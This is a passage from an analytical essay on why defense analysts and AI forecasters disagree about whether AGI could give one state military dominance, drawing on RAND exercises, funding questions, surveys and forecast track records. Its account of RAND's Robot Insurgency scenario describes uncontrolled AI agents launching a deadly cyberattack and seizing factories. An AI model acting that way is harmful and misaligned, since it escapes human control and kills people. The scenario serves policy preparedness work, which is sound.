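Suppose a crash program to reach AGI first would cost $50 billion. It would be worth $100 billion if being first brought a lasting advantage, and nothing otherwise. Wrongly funding the program or wrongly rejecting it would cost the same $50 billion, so the method doesn't favor either choice. The government would have to judge whether the chance of a lasting advantage is above 50 percent.

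Matan Chorev and Joel Predd apply the planning approach in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay that RAND lists among its publications. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each disrupted a president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying forces beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of what followed. Chorev and Predd conclude that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI, because events could force them to make decisions this decade, or even during the current presidential term.

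The essay argues for contingency planning, though its title sounds like a forecast of disaster. Its examples are all surprises that happened. A fair test of the advice would also count the crises that officials prepared for but that never happened, since those plans cost money too.

### What the Day After AGI exercises found

RAND's exercises apply the same approach through a game. Smith and colleagues write that AGI's possible effects are so large, and their form so uncertain, that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they put participants in invented crises and record what they wish they had.

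A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's senior national security advisers. Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have begun to take over factories.

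The four sessions had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had only officials, and another had one official among its twelve players.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. These responses were hard to combine, and the players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would help in either case, such as hardening military communications and isolating suspect datacenters.

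These results are evidence about how prepared the government is and don't measure how likely such a crisis is. The designers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead so that players would think about the short term. They emphasized loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large, while conceding that it is unclear how it would happen.

A second scenario, Two Moonshots, bears directly on dominance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes six runs of it. China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a leading US company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

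Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were drawn to an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the US lead.

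Players in RAND's exercises wanted a way to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. This suggests that the most important thing to know is how likely that advantage is, which RAND's analysts leave out when they write only that it "might" happen. Habit can explain why they don't give a probability, but it doesn't justify a government doing without one.

### Government clients and what they might want

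According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, US federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71 percent, of the $469.7 million RAND took in during the 2025 fiscal year. That includes $185 million from the Army, the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies. Private companies supplied less than 1 percent of RAND's total revenue. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put the federal share at 92 percent, but that figure covers only US contracts and grants, not donations.

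The US government gave at least $1.49 billion to the 50 leading American think tanks from 2019 to 2023, and $1.4 billion of it went to RAND, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. But RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, while CNAS took $6.6 million from big military contractors over the same period.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris studied whether such money changes what analysts publish about nuclear weapons. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, they checked the funding of 45 top foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. All 45 think tanks acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both.

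*Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas's summary of their study, reports a few cases of outright censorship, including a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Self-censorship was more common, and most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to it. But Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the most influence by choosing which questions and institutes to support.

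That is good evidence that analysts feel pressure, but weak evidence about how much the pressure changes their published work. Every think tank in the sample took the money, so there was no unfunded group to compare them with, and most don't disclose the size of the donations.

Other cases show an effect on wording more directly. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, then asked only for "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The Quincy Institute notes that the center had previously received over $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally.

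The Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas* describes a larger study by Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp, who analyzed more than a million sentences from 26 university energy centers. The centers that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies were significantly more positive about natural gas. Donors may have picked centers that already favored gas, so the correlation doesn't prove that funding changed the centers' views. The study measured how favorable the reports were, not how certain, and a funder could make an analyst more favorable without making the analyst hedge more.

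It is unclear which way government money would push RAND on AI and military dominance. The Navy is paying for twelve new missile submarines and would presumably dislike a forecast that AI will expose them. An official who wants a bigger AI budget would benefit from a frightening forecast about powerful new weapons. The word "might" suits them both, but almost any other wording would also suit someone at the Pentagon, so we can predict very little about RAND's wording from who its clients are.

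*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding, for promoting AI "doom". If RAND's researchers wrote to please the government, they should have become more dismissive of AGI under this administration. They didn't obviously become so, since Mitre called AGI "plausible" in 2025 and Root wrote of its "possible emergence" in June 2026. But AI improved enormously between those dates, and an author who keeps the same words while the evidence gets stronger has arguably become more cautious, so this comparison is far from conclusive.

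### The donors behind RAND's AGI work

A bigger problem for the client explanation is that no client ordered the research. RAND started the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative itself. Kreps and colleagues disclose that RAND paid for it out of operating income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Operating income comes largely from government work, so clients indirectly help to pay. But RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients.

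Some of the gifts are public:

- $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*
- $6 million some time after July 2024, which RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, assigned to the center that then housed the initiative, according to Open Philanthropy
- $2.5 million in May 2025 for several programs, including a research fund on emerging technology and security, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*

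These gifts total $19 million, which is small compared with RAND's yearly income but could pay for a lot of research on one subject. Not all of the money went to work on AGI. Donations to RAND from all sources rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025.

In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz objected to $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023 and to RAND's "personal and financial connections" to Anthropic and OpenAI. Matheny had been one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic, and an adjunct RAND researcher had sat on OpenAI's board. Cruz argued that RAND later had an outsized role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view protected established companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that a small circle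 of donors has put more than $1 billion into the issue of AI's "existential risk".

RAND says in its publications that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". A RAND spokesperson played down the organization's part in the executive order, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it believes technology has drastically improved human well-being, and denied that it promotes science-fiction doom scenarios.

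The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) criticizes Matheny's ties to Open Philanthropy, but fairly adds that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such funding would give the donors' views more prominence even if no one changed what they wrote.

RAND's statement and the critics' suspicion could both be partly right, since the donors may have greatly influenced what RAND studies without influencing any of its findings. In 2018, Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as barely relevant to nuclear war. By 2025, RAND had a center for the geopolitics of AGI and was asking former officials how they would fight a rogue AI. Advances in AI would have drawn more attention to the subject anyway, but the gifts probably helped RAND build a program around it.

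However, the donors are a poor explanation for the word "might". Geist and Lohn wrote that AI "could" make nuclear war winnable "in an extreme case" five years before the gifts listed above. It is also unclear what these donors would want to read. Someone worried about uncontrolled AI might like confident statements about how powerful AI will be, but dislike confident statements that the first country to build it will win, since those encourage a race.

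The people who pay for warnings about AI also often get richer when AI companies do well. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and that in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both still heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the field's next wave of money depended on two AI companies going public.

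### What AI companies and forecasters gain from sounding confident

Commercial incentives are easier to see on the AI side. A company that must raise billions of dollars gains if investors believe that AI will soon be the main source of national power. The same belief helps it hire, because talented people like to work on what matters most, and helps it lobby in Washington. In early 2025, Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep limits on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that the limits were important for national security. That may well be correct, but the limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

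Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published Situational Awareness, and readers who believed the essays had a reason to invest with him. But he may have started the firm because he sincerely expected AGI by about 2027. Putting money behind a forecast is decent evidence that the forecaster believes it, though not that the forecast is right. The fund also depends only on the forecast of fast AI progress, not on the forecast of military dominance. It could profit from chips and electricity even if AI never helped anyone find missile submarines.

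AI companies have reasons to sound modest, too. A company that says its product will let one state conquer the others invites its government to take it over and rival states to sabotage it. Talk of conquest also frightens the public. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over misleading statements, so its lawyers have a reason to add warnings to its forecasts. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by late November, according to Chen.

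Amodei responded to the suspicion of salesmanship in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay. He wrote that he had mostly avoided talking up AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can come across as propagandists. His decision to delay Anthropic's next model is better evidence against that suspicion than any such statement, since it presumably cost the company something.

Money does not seem to be the main cause of confidence, because the people with the largest financial stakes in AI companies are not consistently the most confident about dominance. Aschenbrenner fits the financial explanation fairly well. But Amodei runs one of the most valuable AI companies and calls the defeat of nuclear deterrence only "possible". Wang was running an AI company when he and his co-authors wrote "could conceivably", and the OpenAI paper does not forecast dominance. Kokotajlo helped write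 one of the most dramatic forecasts after he had left OpenAI and risked his shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company.

Incentives explain confidence about when superhuman AI will arrive better than confidence that it would bring military dominance. Investors need AI to keep improving in the near term, and company leaders are most confident that it will. But trends in computing power and test scores support the same claim, so we can't tell from the leaders' wording alone whether their confidence comes from financial interest or evidence.

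### Genre and audience compared with employer

The RAND and Perry World House volume comes close to a natural experiment because its editors didn't impose a definition of AGI and printed the chapters "as submitted", apart from checking the spelling and editing lightly for consistency. In one chapter, Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. In another, Fearon argues that AGI is not likely to undo nuclear deterrence. The most cautious text in the book is the introduction, which offers no single prediction and presents the disagreements as dilemmas for policymakers. The editors who wrote it included Mitre and Predd, who also used "might" elsewhere.

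RAND is willing to publish firm claims when a named outside author makes them. But the chapters had the same publisher, form and readers, and still reached different conclusions about how dangerous the race is. So genre doesn't determine what people conclude, though it may affect how firmly they write.

OpenAI's paper is the reverse case, in which an AI company wrote to help national security leaders make policy. Pruet and colleagues interviewed such leaders, none of whom expressed confidence in predicting this future. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told them that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, thought that AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone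 whose jaw is wired shut. The paper's caution closely matches that of its interviewees.

The authors' backgrounds may matter as well as their readers. Jason Pruet appears to be the same researcher who co-wrote the Los Alamos paper on preserving deterrence, so he may have brought some of the caution with him to OpenAI.

Geist's work allows a comparison within one career. He and Lohn hedged their conclusions with "could" in a 2018 RAND report based on workshops where the participants disagreed. In the 2023 book he published under his own name, he was certain, by Fearon's account, that AI can't solve the problem of combining sensor data. The topics differ somewhat and the works are five years apart, but he was a RAND researcher throughout.

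The table compares two rules. The employer rule is that people at security institutions hedge and people in the AI world sound sure. The genre rule is that people hedge in papers written to inform policymakers and sound sure in essays and books that argue their own case, whether they think AI would bring military dominance or not.

| Text | Author's world | Form | Wording | Employer rule | Genre rule |
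|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre, 2025 | Security | Testimony | "Might" | Right | Right |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Security | Workshop report | "Could" | Right | Right |
| Geist, 2023 | Security | Book | Certain | Wrong | Right |
| Fearon, 2025 | Security | Signed chapter | "Not likely" | Wrong | Right |
| Zweibelson | Security | Signed article | "Will" | Wrong | Right |
| Pruet and colleagues, 2026 | AI | Policy paper | A hypothetical | Wrong | Right |
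| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | AI | Policy paper | "Could conceivably" | Wrong | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI | Essay | "Seems likely" | Right | Right |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI | Essay | "Possible" | Wrong | Wrong |

The genre rule is right for eight of the nine texts and the employer rule for three. Nine well-known texts are not a random sample, and some of the labels are debatable. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues strongly for its own plan, so a reader could call it an essay, which would lower the genre rule's score to seven. Amodei would count as confident if the table used his comparison of mice and men instead of his sentence on submarines. Still, the employer rule would do badly under any reasonable labeling, because so many security scholars are confident.

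Genre may partly result from confidence, since people who have made up their minds tend to write essays, while undecided people prefer to organize workshops. Group authorship probably matters too. Kent's colleagues all approved the phrase "a serious possibility" though they had very different odds in mind. People writing and reviewing a RAND report together can likewise agree on "might", even if each would give a fairly definite number when asked alone.

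## Are defense analysts unfamiliar with AI trends, or AI forecasters with nuclear forces?

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that neither side knows the other's subject. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy said that the people who understand AI best aren't experts on nuclear deterrence, and that nuclear specialists may not keep up with the latest AI. If this is the main cause, people who know both fields should mostly agree with each other, and people who learn the other field should change their minds.

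### What senior security figures told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, thank by name 18 people they spoke with for the company's paper on international security. The 18 include former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, RAND chief executive Jason Matheny, five current or former leaders of US nuclear weapons laboratories and programs, and the company's own chief economist.

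An interviewee the paper doesn't name said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard that AI is improving quickly but don't believe it strongly enough to act, so another briefing wouldn't help much. Pruet and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers places to experiment safely with AI.

The officials Jack Shanahan describes, torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add, have a similar problem. Richard Danzig's comparison with a feast and a wired jaw is instead about absorbing AI, which a military could fail to do even if it believed in the technology completely. Both men are familiar with AI. Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Danzig wrote a 2025 RAND paper on AI and cybersecurity subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now".

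None of the interviewees felt able to predict the outcome, but ignorance of AI can't be the main reason, given how much Matheny and Shanahan know about it. Some interviewees were bolder on narrower points. Few AI company leaders have made a stronger claim than Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, who said that whoever quietly used AI to deliver fusion power or a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world".

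Interviews like these can't show how common any opinion is. The paper doesn't list the questions or count how many people held each view, and OpenAI's staff chose both the interviewees and the quotations. Three of the 18 interviewees work at Los Alamos, where Pruet appears to have worked. OpenAI also sells the technology it wants officials to try. The interviews are decent evidence that some experienced people worry about their colleagues' grasp of AI, but a survey would better show whether they are right.

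### When security practitioners expect AGI

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first public survey of this kind among national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of those 111, 87 percent had served in the US government.

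The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system (for artificial superintelligence) as AI significantly beyond humans in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of each. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median best guess for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said AGI would never lead to it.

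These answers suggest that the practitioners take AGI seriously. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a member of the AI 2027 team, reports that when the team released its scenario in April 2025, its members' own median forecasts for an explosion of AI progress ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Jim Mitre of RAND, who had called AGI "plausible" in 2025 without giving a date, gave the keynote at the survey's launch. Most of the practitioners gave a year when asked for one confidentially. Some of the vagueness in published defense writing therefore probably comes from its genre, as the earlier comparison suggested, rather than from a lack of opinions.

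The closest comparison for AI researchers is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A third survey, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), asked foreign policy experts about AI and world order. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
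|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US security practitioners | April–July 2026 | When will AI have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 published AI researchers | 2023 | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Brandt and Segal | Foreign policy experts, 362 responses | April–June 2026 | How concentrated will the ability to build frontier AI be by 2035? | 46% expect a few actors, 54% expect dozens |

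Security practitioners gave a date for AGI 15 years earlier than AI researchers did, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The researchers answered in 2023, and their estimate had already moved 13 years closer over the previous year. Their definition was also stricter, because a machine that matched human intelligence in everything would still fail it if it cost more than a person. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that these practitioners are behind on AI.

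The respondents may not be typical, though. IST recruited through professional networks and referrals, and 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials with little interest in the subject were unlikely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering more than 70 questions about it. In the extreme case, if all 239 people who didn't complete the survey expected AGI after 2035, the share expecting it by 2035 would fall from 80 percent to about 25 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

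The respondents think their own profession is behind on AI. When asked about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, they most often mentioned the speed of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Their criticism is probably fair, although people in most professions think their colleagues are slower than they are. Some respondents also complained that leaders make the opposite mistake, overrating today's AI and underrating the difficulty of fitting it into military equipment.

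They also worried about who would teach officials about AI. Several of the people OpenAI interviewed wanted the government to work with technology companies to build a common understanding of AI. Many of IST's respondents thought that officials already depend too much on companies for their facts, and wanted the government to be able to test AI systems itself. Officials who learn about AI mainly from the companies that sell it may learn more about the technology but come away with a poorer understanding of its limits.

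Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave forecasts that contradicted themselves, such as a later year for a 10 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance, and two more gave all three years in reverse order. Many experienced officials evidently have little practice at putting odds on their opinions, which may be another reason they use words like "might" in their writing.

The CFR survey reached a less specialized group. Among respondents who rated their own knowledge, 73 percent considered themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent with technical developments in AI. More than half expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, which would make it hard for any single state to get the long lead that dominance requires. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were much more likely to expect a few leaders than those aged 65 and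 older (61 percent versus 32 percent). Familiarity with AI might explain some of that difference, but Brandt and Segal break down the answers by age, not familiarity.

### Early dates without dominance

Practitioners who expect AGI soon don't seem to expect it to let one state dominate the rest. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how AI would change conflict, the largest group of respondents, 32 percent, was unsure. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional wars, and 15 percent expected no significant change. One respondent wrote that the military that learns fastest would outperform the others "even if the AI itself is slightly worse", which is close to what Danzig told OpenAI.

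Only 42 people answered the section on nuclear weapons. Of these, 76 percent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, but they most feared an accident, such as a false warning that leads to a launch during a crisis. Several also worried that a weaker state might build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions. Aschenbrenner's essay is about a different nuclear danger.

IST's published results contain no estimate of the chance that AI would let one state disarm another. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, covers treaties, standards and the US–China balance, but not AGI's arrival or whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. So the surveys are fairly good evidence against the claim that engaged security practitioners dismiss AGI, but only indirect evidence of what they think AGI would do.

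### What AI-side writing skips

The claim that AI forecasters are unfamiliar with nuclear forces is easier to support than the claim that defense analysts are unfamiliar with AI trends. *Introducing AI 2027* presents six members of the scenario's team, including a venture capitalist and a champion forecaster, and describes none of them as a specialist in war or nuclear weapons. The team may have consulted such specialists. Aschenbrenner gave each method of defeating a deterrent only a sentence or two.

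Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani have made the most accessible corrections. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security, and Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House, so neither is purely a nuclear specialist. They rely on experts on particular weapons, such as Thomas MacDonald on mobile launchers and Laura Grego on missile defense. Most of their corrections concern steps that AI writers leave out rather than false statements.

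Finding a weapon, for example, is only part of destroying it. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers, Winter-Levy explained, the attacker narrows down where a launcher is and then bombards the area with nuclear warheads. AI helps by shrinking the area, so the attacker needs fewer warheads. But the attack might still involve hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons, and a president would have to order it. An essay about better sensors and tiny drones can make the same operation sound much less destructive. Better sensors also do little against command bunkers 700 meters underground, which could survive a direct hit.

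Someone who judges missile defense by Israel's Iron Dome will make a similar mistake and think that protecting the continental United States from Russia or China is closer to being solved than it is. Iron Dome is effective, but it protects small areas of a small country from fairly small rockets. A US defense would have to stop missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and might arrive from unexpected directions among decoys.

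AI forecasters' scenarios also tend to move quickly from an invention to a working force, though Aschenbrenner allowed a few years for this and expected robot factories to do the building. Winter-Levy objects that armed forces would still have to test the new systems, rewrite their doctrine and reorganize, which usually takes much longer than the invention did. He admits that nobody knows how much longer. A government that feared for its survival might move much faster than the Pentagon buys things now.

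Even a state that could disarm its rivals might not do so. The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union and never used that advantage to impose its will, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. It also lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far superior technology. Winter-Levy concludes that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things, and he is right that the ability to win a war doesn't guarantee political control. His examples are weaker as evidence about superintelligence. The United States had few atomic bombs in the late 1940s, so victory would have been far from certain, and fighting an insurgency is a different task from disarming a government.

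### Whether the corrections changed anyone's claims

There is little sign that criticism changed the best-known texts. Delaney cites criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy* by individuals at RAND and two AI research organizations, and a reply by Dan Hendrycks and a co-author. Hendrycks defended the paper's claims at roughly their original strength. Amodei took the nuclear objection seriously in January 2026 but left it out of his June essay. It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner has reconsidered his view.

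Newer writing from the AI side, such as Pimpale's analysis and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is better informed about nuclear forces and more cautious about whether AI would bring dominance over the strongest states. Delaney points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and doubts that tiny drones could disable every missile.

Among these writers, those who discuss nuclear forces in more detail make weaker claims about defeating them. Perhaps they learned how hard that would be. But people who already had doubts may also have been more inclined to look into the details.

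Knowing about the nuclear problem doesn't make AI writers skeptical, either. Delaney listed nuclear deterrence as a reason for doubt, but still estimated about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. This estimate is about China's beliefs, but Delaney thinks they would be closely related to the truth.

### People with a foot in both fields

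RAND's AGI staff are a good test of whether unfamiliarity with AI explains defense analysts' caution, because they know the debate about AI. Mitre and Joel Predd have worked on AGI for years and still hedge their claims with "plausible" and "might". RAND also publishes with AI researchers. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), which argues that Europe needs a preparedness plan, has authors from RAND, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cambridge and a German AI institute, among others.

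Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, ranked first in RAND's forecasting program, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The ranking rewards accurate forecasts, which a person can make without knowing much about military technology such as sonar. But it shows that at least one of the program's best performers is also a leading AI forecaster. Lifland did well by RAND's standards without becoming a skeptic about fast AI progress.

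Learning about AI evidently doesn't push everyone toward the forecasters' view. If Jason Pruet is the researcher who co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, he moved from a nuclear weapons laboratory to an AI company and was cautious in both places. Edward Geist of RAND knows enough theoretical computer science to base an argument on it, and he is among the most certain that AI will not provide perfect knowledge of the battlefield.

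Unfamiliarity can even lead people to overrate a technology, because they know little about the obstacles it faces. The nuclear-security experts at RAND's 2017 workshop had more faith in AI's ability to find missile launchers than the machine-learning researcher's group did. Some AI writers may also overrate AI because they know little about nuclear forces and assume that an arsenal is an easy target.

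*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. But worried people have more reason to learn those ideas, so the finding doesn't show that learning them causes worry. Similarly, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Such people are presumably also less likely to join an AGI project at RAND.

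A better test would be to ask nuclear specialists and AI researchers how likely a disarming strike is to succeed, have each group spend a few weeks learning from the other, and then ask again. Some of IST's respondents said that in recent months they had come to expect AGI sooner. Exposure to new AI therefore probably changes when people expect AGI, but there is no comparable evidence that it changes how likely they think military dominance is.

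Unfamiliarity with the other field seems to be a significant reason that some officials still treat AGI as remote and some AI writers passed over the hardest parts of a nuclear attack. It explains much less of the disagreement between people who have studied both subjects. Pimpale and Winter-Levy, for example, disagree even though both follow AI closely and work from much the same facts about nuclear forces.

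## Whose forecasts of AI progress have held up better?

AI forecasters have predicted fairly well how fast AI would improve and when it would reach particular abilities. General-purpose forecasters have mostly expected too little progress, and defense research organizations have published almost no forecasts that anyone can score. These track records are some help in deciding whom to believe, but so far they mostly concern AI's progress and leave open whether its abilities have given anyone a military advantage.

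### What can be scored

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

A forecast without a probability can't be scored, because the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Readers could supply a number, but the middle 80 percent of participants in Kucharski's quiz took "might happen" to mean anything from 15 to 60 percent. If the event then happened, the forecast would score 0.72 for a reader who had assumed 15 percent and 0.16 for one who had assumed 60 percent. A missing date is just as bad, because a statement that AGI may arrive, with no deadline, can come true but can never turn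 out false.

The AI 2027 team's forecasts since August 2026 may also be hard to judge, because they describe what would happen if developers went as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has already delayed one training run on purpose, and if other developers do the same, that condition won't be met.

### The forecasting tournament

The clearest scores come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which convened 169 people between June and October 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But those questions also covered renewable energy,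 carbon capture and bioweapons, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the groups could still differ in accuracy on AI.

According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated AI progress on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

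They also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had reportedly given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and AI specialists 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores on the question are therefore:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- AI specialists: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

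Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have received. The specialists' score is only slightly better, although they considered the event 3.7 times as likely. A single question is weak evidence, since people who give 8.6 percent to each of a dozen unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. It is more worrying that the forecasts underestimated progress on the olympiad and all three tests, but these four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have made all of them.

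Lifland made the same mistake at about the same time. In July 2022 he admitted that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. His median date for AGI then moved from 2060 to 2050.

The Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked the panel about AGI. It also repeated, for the first time, a question from the panel's first round in 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040. Most of the panel's important questions won't be resolved for years. The superforecasters also disagree widely. A quarter of them expect AI to solve at least 60 percent of the hard problems on a competitive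 programming test by 2030, although the median forecast is low.

The Institute asked its panel of experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress, meaning that AI was doing years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23 percent. In late 2025 the Institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, and it became one of the panel's best-known numbers. But the answer doesn't directly measure that chance, because an expert who was certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" should have given the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that all of them would.

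Superforecasters, whose predictions are scored for accuracy, are perhaps the closest stand-in for cautious defense analysts, since they tend to distrust predictions of dramatic change. But RAND's analysts are a different group and shouldn't be blamed for the superforecasters' misses.

### AI 2027 against events

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenario in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast AI had actually progressed compared with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

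| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. At 65 percent of that pace, reaching these milestones would take 32 to 51 months, putting them between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team pushed this range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

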